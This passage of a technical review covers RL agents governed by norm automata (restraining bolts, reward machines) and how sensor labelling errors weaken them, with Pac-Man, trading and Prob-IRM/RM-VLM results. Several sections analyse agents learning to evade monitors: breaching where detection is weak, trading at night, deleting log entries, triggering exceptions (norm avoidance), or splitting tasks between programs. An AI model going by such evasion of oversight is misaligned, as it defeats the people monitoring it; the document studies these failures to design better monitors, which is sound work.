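This was probably a failure of training, because the DQN agents did much better when a third norm was added. The new norm required the agent to stop for one turn after eating a ghost, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. With this norm and a new set of penalties, the DQN agents won 77% of games and missed the deadline in 12%. The PPO agents won 90% and almost always stopped after eating a ghost.

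Allowing the blue ghost removes the conflict, since the agent can meet the deadline by eating it. The DQN agents then missed the deadline in 17% of games and ate 0.21 forbidden ghosts per game. A second set of penalties lowered these figures to 8% and 0.05 and barely changed the win rate, so the first set was far from ideal for this algorithm.

Using the same norms, Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of *b* by applying the formula with different values to the policies from their search. With larger values, the formula selected policies under which the agents missed the deadline only slightly less often but ate many more forbidden ghosts. The score also rose, because the agents earned points for those ghosts.

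### Learning from the screen

In the final tests, DQN agents learned from images of the game instead of a prepared list of features. The images were grayscale, at a third of their original height and width, and each agent received two consecutive frames to detect movement. A network of the kind used for image recognition processed the frames, and the automaton states were added to its output.

With the ban on all ghosts, the agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, fewer than those that had learned from features, and won 88% of games. With the exception for blue ghosts, violations rose to 0.10 per game, because edible ghosts turn pale, which makes their colors hard to distinguish. With only the duty to eat a ghost before 100 points, the agents missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%. The best agent missed it in 7% and won 86%, performing about as well as the agents that had learned from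 features.

Training from images failed for every set of norms that combined the ban with the deadline. The penalty for eating a ghost comes at once, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, so it is hard for the agent to connect the later penalty with its cause. The automata did not cause this failure, since they received correct labels directly from the game even when the agent saw only images.

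## How the detection of events fails

The theorems about reward machines and restraining bolts assume correct labels. With wrong labels, the agent still learns a policy for the trace that the labelling function produces, but that trace no longer matches what happened. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) trains agents on rewards computed from a learned labelling function. It therefore distinguishes the true task from the "surrogate" task that the agent optimizes, which has the same automaton and world but estimated labels.

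Parac and colleagues call the assumption of perfect labels a "key limitation" of earlier methods. Neufeld and colleagues concede that assuming a labelling function is given would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and they leave it to other techniques, such as object detection in images, to supply one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that the vast majority of work combining deep learning with such task specifications does not consider labelling errors.

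*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of that work, lists several causes of wrong labels: sensor noise, modelling errors, too little data and facts the agent cannot observe. A self-driving car may fail to detect a red light because slush covers the camera, the sun dazzles it or a truck blocks the view.

### Kinds of labelling failure

The hardest gap to notice is a missing proposition for a relevant event. The trader's *t* stands for a trade in the company's shares. If the agent buys options on those shares instead, it still profits from the secret. Every label is correct by its definition, so testing the sensors more thoroughly would not reveal the gap.

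A sensor can also miss an event that does have a proposition. The file log supplies *i*, but a client may mention a planned takeover in a phone call, which the log does not cover. The opposite error is a false alarm, as when a classifier marks a public brochure as confidential because it carries the client's letterhead.

Some labels are correct but arrive late. Suppose the agent opens a file, trades on the next step, and the company publishes two steps after that. The true trace is {i}, {t}, {}, {p}. If the log records the file opening two steps late, the automaton reads {}, {t}, {i}, {p} and treats the trade as lawful, with a short ban after it. A late news feed causes the reverse error. If publication registers one step late, the lawful trace {i}, {p}, {t} becomes {i}, {}, {p, t}, and the automaton counts the trade as a breach.

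The order of events can also be lost when the agent and the monitor run on different clocks. De Giacomo and colleagues point out an unstated assumption of the original restraining bolt, that the agent's features and the monitor's fluents arrive at the same moments. Suppose the agent acts every minute, but the monitor reads one label a day that lists everything since the previous label. On a day labelled {i, t}, the agent may have traded in the morning and opened the file in the afternoon, which is lawful, or opened the file first and then traded, which is a breach. The automaton moves from *free* to *violated* in both cases.

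The clock added to the bolt is a second automaton, which reads the finer trace and determines at each step whether the monitor's automaton moves. If the monitor is a reward machine, a program can merge it with the clock into a single machine in polynomial time. The designer has to choose the clock carefully, because the monitor discards the labels of every step on which the clock does not tick. If the clock ticks only at the close of trading, the monitor would miss the opening of a file at noon, unless the fluents also record what happened earlier in the day.

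Finally, errors may repeat. A classifier usually gives the same answer each time it reads the same file, so if it misses 5% of confidential files, three readings will all fail for close to 5% of them. If its errors were independent, all three would fail for only 0.0125%.

Treating repeated readings as independent evidence can also make a robot overconfident. In an example by Li and colleagues, a mining robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite, and estimates a 30% chance that a cell contains gold. If it counts every dig there as independent evidence, its estimated chance of having found gold rises to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after *k* digs. The true chance stays at 30%, since either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. Robots trained with these estimates dug repeatedly in the same place before heading for the depot. Parac and colleagues calculate a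 similar rise, from 65% to 96%, for a robot that stays in one cell while its coffee sensor gives the same reading three times. However, they found little practical effect in their experiments.

### Errors that the automaton remembers

Under a rule without memory, such as a speed limit, a wrong label affects the verdict on one step. An automaton carries the error forward because it computes each state from the one before. Li and colleagues note that one wrong estimate of the state therefore affects all later estimates. The error lasts until a later label would lead to the same state from both the true state and the mistaken one.

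For the trader, this depends on which event the sensors get wrong. The table assumes the version of the machine that penalizes every forbidden trade and keeps running:

| Error | Effect | Automaton is correct again after |
|---|---|---|
| Missed *i* | the agent can trade on the secret without penalty | publication, or another receipt that the log records |
| False *i* | lawful trades count as breaches | a recorded publication, or a real receipt |
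| Missed *p* | lawful trades count as breaches | the next recorded publication, or a new receipt |
| False *p* | the ban ends too early | the real publication, or another recorded receipt |
| Missed *t* during a ban | one breach goes unpenalized | the same step |
| False *t* during a ban | one penalty without a breach | the same step |

If the sensors miss a receipt, the entire ban goes unenforced. Suppose a ban lasts 60 steps and the sensors miss 5% of events. With a speed limit, that miss rate would leave about three of 60 steps unenforced, and the driver could not tell which. With the trader's automaton, 5% of bans never begin. The average share of unenforced steps is the same, but the agent can trade as often as it likes throughout a missed ban. On every step of that ban, it also receives the code for *free*, which it has learned to associate with trades that bring no penalty.

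A false receipt has the opposite effect. The automaton moves to *restricted* and stays there until a publication is detected, but there is no secret for the company to publish. The ban can last indefinitely unless a real secret arrives later and the company publishes that one. False publications end bans too early. If the news feed produces one on 1% of steps, a ban that should last 60 steps has only a 55% chance of lasting that long.

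Errors also become more likely when a task involves more events. Parac and colleagues tested agents that had to visit several places in order, with sensors at 80% confidence. The agents did well with up to three places, worse with four and much worse with five. If each detection has a 0.8 probability of being right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.51 for three places and 0.33 for five. These agents also had to learn the reward machine, which requires enough error-free examples, so an agent that is given the machine may cope better with long tasks.

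In another of their tests, a machine learned from noisy data did better with noisy labels than the machine that was correct for perfect labels. In the coffee task, a label that contains both *coffee* and *office* takes the correct machine straight from its initial state to success. When the sensors for both are noisy, the agent's estimate of the machine's state has a small chance of making this jump wrongly on every step, and the chance accumulates over the episode. Parac and colleagues attribute the learned machine's better performance to such errors accumulating more slowly.

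### Rare events and false alarms

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63%, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Over a year of 250 trading days, with one step per day, the chance is 92%. If nothing ended a false ban, the trader would be free to trade on only about 91 of those days on average. To keep the yearly chance of a false ban below 5%, the rate could be no higher than about 0.02% per step.

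How much an alarm means also depends on how common the event is. According to Bayes' rule,

P(event | alarm) = hit rate × prior / [hit rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior)],

where the prior is the event's probability before the sensor is consulted. Parac and colleagues work through this for the robot on the office grid, which has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines. The coffee sensor detects 99% of machines and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cells. Its alarms are nevertheless right only 65% of the time, because there are so many cells without coffee. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the same formula gives 48%.

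Violations and their triggers are often much rarer than that. Suppose the trader receives confidential information on one step in 1,000, and the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over 10,000 steps, the detector would catch an average of 9.5 of the ten receipts and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms would be correct, so an automaton that acts on every alarm would impose roughly ten unjustified bans for each justified one. Compliance staff could review the roughly 110 alarms and lift the false bans. This may be practical at this volume, but the automaton would no longer work alone.

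High average accuracy can hide poor detection of the event a rule forbids. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 episodes of random behavior in the office and measured their F1 scores. This score combines the share of reported events that are real with the share of real events that are detected, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.95 for mail and 0.94 for coffee, but only 0.59 for the decorations, which the robot must not step on. With these classifiers, even agents that had the correct reward machine did not reach the best performance.

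### When a larger penalty helps

A designer who knows that the sensors miss some breaches may want to raise the penalty to compensate. Whether this works depends on which event the sensors miss. The following analysis does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Take the earlier example, in which a forbidden purchase gains 10 now, the lawful alternative is worth 4.64, and the penalty *c* must exceed 5.36. Suppose the sensors always detect the receipt of information but detect each forbidden trade only with probability *d*. The expected penalty is then *dc*, so compliance requires

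c > 5.36 / d.

If the sensors detect half of the trades, the threshold doubles to about 10.7. If they detect one in ten, it rises to 53.6. As long as *d* is above zero, some penalty is large enough.

False reports of trades complicate this, because they make waiting costly too. Suppose that on each of the five steps of waiting, the sensor wrongly reports a trade with probability *f*, and each false report costs the agent *c* while the ban continues. Discounting makes five steps count as about 4.52, so the condition becomes

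c (d − 4.52 f) > 5.36.

With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.01, the threshold rises from 10.7 to 11.8. But if *f* is above about 0.11, the bracket is negative and no penalty makes waiting the better choice. A larger penalty would then make waiting even worse compared with buying at once, because the agent expects more penalties for waiting than for trading.

Suppose the sensors detect every trade but miss the receipt of information. The automaton stays in *free*, the agent receives the code for *free*, and the trade brings no penalty because the machine classifies it as lawful. The penalty *c* therefore does not enter the agent's calculation, and the agent buys because buying is worth 10 and waiting 4.64. If the log misses 5% of receipts, the agent trades on inside information in that 5% of cases, however large *c* is.

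Improving the agent's own memory would not help, since an agent that remembers opening the file still gains nothing by waiting. An auditor who found such trades later could penalize them. But if the agent's own state does not show where its forecast came from, the problem would be the same as in the original example without an automaton, where no penalty deters only the unlawful purchases. The designer of a rule with memory should therefore put more effort into detecting the event that starts the ban than into detecting the breach.

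### Training shifts behavior towards what the sensors miss

The detection rates have been fixed so far, but in practice they depend on how the agent breaks the rule, and training can change how it does so. Suppose the trader can buy the same shares on the main exchange or on a small foreign one. The broker's record includes 95% of purchases on the main exchange but only 10% of those abroad. Higher fees abroad reduce the gain from 10 to 9. The designer sets the penalty at 10, well above the 5.64 needed for the main exchange.

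During a ban, buying on the main exchange is worth 10 − 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, waiting is worth 4.64, and buying abroad is worth 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore learns to buy abroad. The next table compares 100 bans before training, when the agent still acts haphazardly, with 100 bans afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Buys on the main exchange | 40 | 0 |
| Buys abroad | 10 | 100 |
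| Waits | 50 | 0 |
| Breaches the monitor records | 39 | 10 |
| Measured compliance | 61% | 90% |
| True compliance | 50% | 0% |

A designer who sees only the monitor's records would conclude that training had worked. The agent tries both exchanges and learns a higher estimate for the one where penalties are rarer. It can do this without knowing about the sensors or planning to deceive anyone. Only a penalty above 43.6 would deter purchases abroad. In general, the penalty must exceed the highest threshold among the ways of breaking the rule, and if the sensors never detect one of them, no penalty will deter it.

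The same incentive applies to the event that starts the ban. If secrets from phone calls are as useful as those from files but never lead to a ban, phone calls become the more valuable source. If the log records events two steps late, the best policy is to buy immediately after opening a file.

Li and colleagues observed a related effect in a simulated traffic task. The agent has to drive through a junction to collect a package and then return home. If it has run a red light, it loses reward when it returns. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so a labelling function that always picks the more likely answer outputs "no violation" whenever the agent reverses. Agents that used these labels often reversed through the junction to save time, even when the light was red.

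Li and colleagues kept training the labelling model on the agent's latest behavior, but more data could not have prevented this because the light was outside the camera's view. The experiment was milder than the trader's case in one respect, because the wrong labels determined only the automaton state that the agent received. The rewards during training came from the true labels, so the agents still lost reward for running red lights. If the wrong labels had also determined the reward, reversing would never have brought a penalty.

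Learning can also move an agent towards situations that the sensors handle well. In another task from Li and colleagues, a robot car has to touch a pillar of the right color, and the labels are least reliable when the car is near the distance that counts as touching. The trained agents did well even with crude labelling methods, and Li and colleagues believe this is because an agent can move closer to the pillar and remove the doubt. Good results on tasks with goals, where the agent gains when a true event is clearly detected, are weak evidence that the same sensors can enforce a ban, because an agent under a prohibition gains when its breach goes undetected.

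Error rates measured before training may therefore be misleading. Li and colleagues collected the initial data for their labelling models from 2,000 episodes of random behavior per setting. In the data for *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a simulated robot arm never handled more than one box in a run, but one of the later tasks required it to pick up three. A trained agent may spend most of its time in situations that rarely occur in such data. Measuring true compliance requires checking a sample of the trained agent's behavior with a method that was not used in its training.

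### Avoiding a norm without breaking it

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a rule even when every label is correct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance. The agent formally follows the norm but creates a situation where the norm does not apply, such as by deliberately triggering an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people apparently adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed outside.

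One of the thesis's artificial examples is a Pac-Man agent that may not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to move next to orange ghosts. Another is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It can wait at a stop to pick up more passengers and then lawfully exceed the limit.

Suppose the bank permits the trading agent to make purchases that it ordered before it received the confidential information. Each morning the agent could order shares in every company, then read the confidential files and cancel the orders that the files make unattractive. The remaining purchases would all fall under the exception, so a normative restraining bolt would refund the penalty for each, as its designers specified.

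The thesis describes a norm as defeated when an exception makes it inapplicable. Acting against a defeated norm is non-compliance but not a violation. Such an act counts as norm avoidance unless there is a justification, and the thesis names two:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to the agent's goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

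As worded, the definition counts an act as avoidance if either condition fails. That cannot be the intention, because in the thesis it is acceptable for a car to drive on the pavement, as the rule permits, when an obstacle blocks the only road. The car meets the first condition but not the second. The thesis's test cases make sense only if meeting one condition is enough to justify an act.

The proposed remedy gives the agent further tables alongside the one for reward. They estimate future violations, defeated norms and non-compliance. The agent counts as responsible for a defeat if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than some other available action would have. It remembers this, and a separate table counts non-compliance with norms for whose defeat it was responsible. The thesis then ranks the tables strictly, in three versions:

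| Version | Order of priorities | Test cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | violations, non-compliance after the agent's own defeats, reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | as Lex, but with reaching goals and then overall compliance before reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but excuses a defeat on a lawful path to another goal | 6 of 6 |

Under Lex, the simplest version, the tram leaves on time. Lex-C also handles cases in which something else has defeated the norm but a lawful detour exists. Lex-O adds cases like that of a household that uses less than its optimal share of a common energy pool to leave some for its neighbors. Using less defeats a rule against buying energy from the national grid, and the household may use this exception because it had another good reason to consume less.

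The trader would be responsible for defeating the ban when it places its morning orders, because it could have placed none. Keeping an order after reading the file would then count as not complying with a ban that the trader itself had defeated. All three versions rank avoiding this above profit, so the trader would give up the scheme even if it were very profitable.

The tests show that the rankings work as intended, but they aren't strong evidence of anything more. The six test cases are tiny worlds without chance events, and each represents one combination of the factors that the thesis had already identified as relevant. In a world with chance events, these strict rankings have the same problem as the car that never leaves the garage, so the thesis suggests allowing a tolerance margin.

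The two better versions also need someone to specify which steps reach a goal, and the list of goals determines which excuses the agent has. If "hold a diversified portfolio" is on the trader's list, the morning orders may look like a lawful way to reach it. The thesis acknowledges that its methods cannot easily separate genuine exceptions from abuse without more expert knowledge, and proposes studying the agent's intentions explicitly.

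The methods also do not cover agents that defeat norms for each other. One program could read the confidential files and pass only the word "buy" to a second program, which trades. The second program never opens a file, so its automaton stays in *free*, and it is not responsible for defeating any norm. The remedy also depends on detection, because the agent needs correct labels for whether an exception applies.

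### Does a separate monitor help?

The original restraining bolt has sensors separate from the agent's, which help when the agent's view of the world is wrong or incomplete. If the trader's software mistakes a confidential report for a public one, a monitor that relies on the same software makes the same mistake, but a file log kept by the bank does not. It is also better if the agent cannot change the log, since an agent that can delete entries may learn to do so to avoid penalties.

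Separate sensors add their own errors, and their clocks have to be synchronized. Even a reliable monitor may react to things the agent cannot sense, as when the waiter's guests change seats.

A monitor's errors do more harm when the agent can predict them. Suppose the monitor misses half of all forbidden trades. If the misses are random, a penalty above 10.7 deters the agent. If that half is instead every forbidden trade made at night, the agent can learn the pattern from its clock. It then complies by day and trades on inside information at night, whatever the penalty. When the labelling function uses only the agent's own state and action, the agent can in principle predict all of its errors, because it has the same information. A separate monitor avoids this problem only to the extent that its failures are unrelated to anything the agent observes.

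Independent errors also make a second detector useful. Suppose two detectors for confidential information each have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the information still arrives on one step in 1,000:

| A ban starts if | Receipts missed | False alarms per step | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| one detector, used alone, gives an alarm | 5% | 1% | 9% |
| either of two gives an alarm | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% |
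| both give an alarm | 9.75% | 0.01% | 90% |

Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm almost eliminates false bans but nearly doubles the number of missed receipts, and no penalty can make up for those misses. Accepting an alarm from either detector has the opposite effect. If both detectors run the same classifier on the same documents, all three rows are identical, so the second detector adds nothing.

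## Learning and acting when labels are uncertain

An automaton that acts on every alarm turns a doubtful reading into a definite state. The alternative is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each automaton state, and let the agent act on it. The trader then receives a number such as 0.69, the probability that a ban is in force, instead of the code for *free* or *restricted*.

### A probability for every automaton state

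Let b(q) be the probability that the automaton is in state *q*. At each step the sensors report a label *o*, which may differ from the true label ℓ. *RM-VLM* updates the belief with this formula:

b′(q′) = (1/Z) Σ b(q) P(ℓ | q) P(o | ℓ)

The sum runs over every pair of an old state *q* and a possible true label ℓ that leads to q′, meaning that δ(q, ℓ) = q′. P(ℓ | q) is the probability, before any sensor reading, that ℓ is the true label given the old state *q*. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

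P(o | ℓ), the probability of the reading o if ℓ is the true label, is a product with one factor per proposition. If the proposition is true, the factor is the sensor's hit rate (true positive rate) when the sensor reports it, and 1 minus the hit rate when it doesn't. If the proposition is false, the false-alarm rate replaces the hit rate.

Suppose the trader starts in *free* and opens a client's file. One in five such files is confidential. A classifier with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% marks this one as confidential. On the next step the trader opens nothing, and the news feed reports that the company has published. The chance of publication on any step is 5%, and the feed has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The trader makes no trades on either step, and the monitor detects this without error.

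| Step | State before | What really happened | Weight | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | the file was confidential | 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | restricted |
| 1 | free | the file was public | 1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | free |
| 2 | restricted | the company published | 0.692 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0329 | free |
| 2 | restricted | the feed was wrong | 0.692 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0066 | restricted |
| 2 | free | either | 0.308 × (0.0475 + 0.0095) = 0.0175 | free |

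Dividing by the total for each step gives a 69% probability of *restricted* after the first step and 12% after the second. An automaton that treated the sensor readings as certain would have moved to *restricted* and then back to *free*, without indicating that either move was doubtful.

### Three ways to track the automaton

In 2022, Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the automaton state. Thresholding rounds the probability of each event to yes or no, usually at 50%, and runs the automaton as if the result were correct. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state but treats the errors at different steps as unrelated. Their own method trains a neural network to predict the automaton state directly from everything the agent has observed and done so far.

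The assumption of independent errors made the mining robot in the previous section overconfident. Suppose half of all files are confidential, and a classifier flags 80% of the confidential files and 20% of the others. When it flags a file, the probability that the file is confidential is 0.80. If the monitor counts that one reading as three independent readings, the odds rise from 4:1 to 64:1 and the probability to 0.985, even though there is no new evidence about the file.

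Independent updating gives a slightly higher probability, 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, because it treats each reading as a separate chance that the agent has just received a secret. The formula from *RM-VLM* also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A network that reads the whole history can learn that a second look at the same file adds no information.

In a 2024 follow-up paper, Li and colleagues proved that acting with uncertain labels is equivalent to acting in a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here, the hidden part includes the automaton state. The choice of labelling model does not change the best possible policy, because the model only processes what the agent has already observed, but a good model makes that policy easier to learn.

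According to the paper, all three methods can give the correct belief if their labelling models are as good as possible and the agent sees the full state of the world. If the agent sees only part of the state, only the method that predicts from the whole history can always do so. The other two can fail because they combine separate judgments about single steps, which leave out how the facts at one step relate to those at the next.

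For example, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and cannot see the kitchen, where each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already. That chance stays the same however long the robot waits. But a robot that updates independently at each step counts every step as a new one-in-three chance that the chore is done, so after ten steps it puts the probability for each chore at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. In the 2024 experiments, robots that updated this way often stayed in the foyer and never cleaned anything.

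### From the mine to camera images

The first experiments used the mining robot. It received a reward of 1 for bringing gold to the depot and lost 0.05 for every move, so digging everywhere was not worthwhile. Li and colleagues gave it estimates of where the gold was and gradually made them less accurate. Thresholding worked well while the errors were small, but it failed as soon as the estimate for one square fell on the wrong side of 50%. Independent updating did poorly overall. A corrected version that counted each square only once was much more robust, but it needs a list of all the squares, which makes it hard to use in larger worlds.

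In the 2024 paper, the robot trained with thresholding often dug at a nearby square that it believed had a 60% chance of gold, but which held pyrite, and then went straight to the depot. With the corrected belief, the robot learned to dig at several squares first. For example, digging at one square with a 60% estimate and another with a 30% estimate gives a 72% chance of gold, if the estimates are independent.

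Li and colleagues then tested the methods with neural networks in the kitchen and in the traffic and robot-car tasks from the previous section. Agents that predicted the automaton state from the history did well in every setting and learned about as fast as an agent that received the true labels. A network with memory but no access to the automaton made little progress in any of them.

During training, however, the successful method needs someone to supply the true automaton states that the network learns to predict, and its rewards also come from the true labels. The agent needs neither after training. The network also works for only one reward machine, and Li and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate where certain transitions of the machine are very rare in the data. Norms usually involve such rare transitions. If the trader received a secret on one step in 1,000, a data set as large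 as the traffic data, which had 103,000 steps, would contain only about 100 examples of a ban beginning.

### Learning the machine from unreliable traces

So far someone has written the automaton by hand. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine from noisy traces while the agent is learning its policy. Parac and colleagues extended the method in a journal article in October 2026. It works as follows:

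1. For every proposition at every step, the method uses Bayes' rule to turn the sensor's reading into a probability that the event occurred.
2. After each episode, it draws ten definite traces from these probabilities. If the coffee sensor's detection has a 90% chance of being right, about nine of the ten traces will contain *coffee* at that step.
3. It sorts the traces by how the episode ended: in success, in failure or in neither. It also adds the beginnings of completed traces as examples of unfinished ones.
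4. A program called ILASP searches for a reward machine that fits the examples. ILASP does inductive logic programming, which means that it learns logical rules from examples.
5. The agent tracks its belief over the states of the new machine by independent updating. Its policy network receives this belief along with the ordinary state.

ILASP can leave examples unexplained, but each one adds a penalty, and ILASP minimizes the length of the rules plus the sum of these penalties. The penalty is high for a trace that came up often in the sampling and low for one that probably resulted from a sensor error. Prob-IRM also adjusts the penalties so that a common outcome doesn't outweigh a rare one.

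The program relearns the machine when its predictions become too poor. After each episode, it computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the final belief assigned to the actual outcome. If the average since the last relearning exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the actual outcome, ILASP searches for a new machine. The new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better score, and the agent then has to learn its policy from scratch.

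To speed up learning, Prob-IRM adds the kind of shaping reward described earlier, with the potential averaged over the belief. States fewer moves from success have higher potential. Suppose the agent is certain it is in a state with potential 3, and a reading then leaves it equally likely to be in another state with potential 3 or in the success state, which has potential 4. With γ = 0.9, the extra reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

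### How well Prob-IRM worked

The 2024 experiments used the office grid and stored the agent's estimates in tables. In the easier setting, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy, or two sensors if the task could begin with either of two events. Each detection had a 90%, 80% or 50% chance of being right. Agents that learned their own machines often did as well as agents with handwritten ones, after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the task with coffee and mail, and the two noisiest versions of a task that involved visiting four places in order.

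When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, the runs at 50% did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 75%.

The 2026 article replaced the tables with neural networks and added a world of moving colored balls, which the agent had to touch in a certain order. It compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives: an agent with a correct handwritten machine, an older method that learns machines but treats every label as correct, and a network with memory but no machine. Detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

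Prob-IRM solved every task, except that one especially difficult set of maps lowered its results on the four-place task at 80%. It usually performed almost as well as the handwritten machine but needed more training. The older method did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy labels. The network with memory failed on all the office tasks and on the hardest ball task.

Learning the machine took less than 0.01% of the computing time for the simple coffee task. For the four-place task at 80%, it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst case.

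Parac and colleagues also tested thresholding with detections that were right 80% of the time. It worked well with a threshold of 70%, but with a threshold of 90% no detection ever counted as an event, so the agent learned nothing. A designer who uses thresholds therefore has to know roughly how reliable the sensors are.

### What a learned machine can leave out

Prob-IRM assumes that someone knows for certain how each episode ended. That is easy to know for a coffee delivery, but for the trader, an auditor would have to establish after every episode whether a breach had occurred, which is most of the work the monitor was supposed to do.

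A learned machine can also omit a condition that the training world always enforced. In an example from the 2026 article, the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Prob-IRM then learns that reaching the office is enough, because the robot never arrives without coffee in the traces. The same could happen with the rule that visitors need permission to enter a restricted area. If the doors in the training building open only after a guard has given permission, the learned machine may leave out the permission condition, and in a building with ordinary doors it would then allow visitors to enter without permission.

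The learned machine may also omit rare breaches because including them would make its rules longer. The article describes a task that the agent can complete at either of two places. Adding the second place to the machine brings a length penalty of 6, but leaving its traces unexplained brings a penalty of only 5, so ILASP leaves it out. As more traces from that place arrive, the penalty for not explaining them rises, and ILASP switches to a machine with only the second place. In theory it can alternate between the two machines forever, though each switch takes more traces than the last, and the hundredth would take about 500 million. If the two places were two ways of breaking a norm, the machine would always be missing one of them.

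Successful training can also make evidence for a prohibition scarce, because an agent that has learned to avoid a forbidden act no longer produces traces that contain it. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra examples from its current reward machine and gives each a quarter of the weight of an observed one. This made learning much faster in the hardest ball task.

### Labels from a vision-language model

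Prob-IRM learns the reward machine but relies on existing sensors. *RM-VLM*, from November 2026, uses the model Gemma 4 to turn a description of the task in ordinary language into a list of propositions and a reward machine. Gemma 4 then labels images from recorded episodes with the propositions that hold in each. A small network learns to reproduce these labels, because running Gemma 4 at every step would be too slow.

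The model wrote a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts, and in all 120 when given a list of propositions written by experts. The experiments on learning policies used machines and propositions written by experts, so they tested the labelling but not the whole process.

*RM-VLM* also uses knowledge of which labels are possible. In one world every object has both a color and a shape. Suppose the agent has to reach a red object, and the labeller has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the labeller reports "red" but no shape, the report is probably an error, and the belief that the agent has reached a red object stays at 6%. If it reports "red" and "circle", that belief rises to 84%. The machines for the robot arm also record physical preconditions. For example, a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer cannot by itself complete a task.

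The next table shows the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task. The methods without a machine imitate the recorded behavior or use the vision-language model to judge the whole task at once.

| World and task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three objects in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: three objects, avoiding triangles | 15% | 95% | 95% |
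| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 44% | 93% | 93% |
| 3D room: three balls, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |

Wrong labels made a large difference in only one of these tasks, closing and locking the drawer and window. The model correctly judged whether the window was open 59% of the time, while always answering "not open" would have been right 64% of the time. Even so, the agent opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of episodes, compared with 59% using thresholded labels and 49% using plain independent updating. With the same labels, a different learning algorithm raised success at closing and locking from 53% to 92%.

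*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns its labelling function from hand-labelled episodes and tracks the automaton as if every predicted label were correct. On the grid, *RM-VLM* matched its final success rates using labels from the vision-language model. This considerably reduces human work, but the grid is also where the model's labels were almost perfect. *RM-VLM* still needs a small set of correctly labelled episodes to measure the hit and false-alarm rates.

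Parac and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Verginis and colleagues that learns the machine and improves the labels at the same time. It rounds uncertain labels to yes or no, learns a machine from them, and updates its estimate of the labelling function as the agent sees more. If the estimate changes too much, learning starts again. The updates depend on recognising when the agent returns to the same state, which is difficult if states are continuous.

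### Noisy rewards are a different problem

The reward for an event may also vary, even when the sensor detects the event correctly. In 2022 Corazza and colleagues studied machines with random rewards, called stochastic reward machines. Random rewards are fairly harmless for an agent that already has the machine, because Q-learning averages them. If the penalty for a forbidden trade is 0 half the time and 12 the other half, the agent learns to expect a penalty of 6.

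Random rewards make a reward machine harder for a program to learn. Two runs with identical labels can bring different rewards, and no machine with fixed rewards can reproduce both. The program has to learn a range or an average reward for each of the machine's transitions.

Wrong labels do not average out in this way, because the automaton carries each error forward.

### Prohibitions in these tests

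Most of the experiments measured whether agents completed tasks, but some included prohibitions. In the office, the robot must not step on the decorations. In most Prob-IRM runs, however, the decoration sensor was perfect. It was noisy only in the tests that added noise to all relevant sensors and in those that used trained classifiers.

The two *RM-VLM* tasks with prohibitions are the ones with triangles and boxes in the table above. *RM-VLM* also tested the triangle task with artificial errors, by flipping each label at random with a fixed probability:

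| Labels flipped | Trusting every label | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 5% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

These are again success rates, judged by the true labels. In a failed episode, the agent may have touched a triangle or run out of time. In the 3D room, the agent failed in 44% of episodes, and the results don't show how often it picked up a box. In both worlds, the agent gained nothing by breaking the rule, except perhaps a shorter path.

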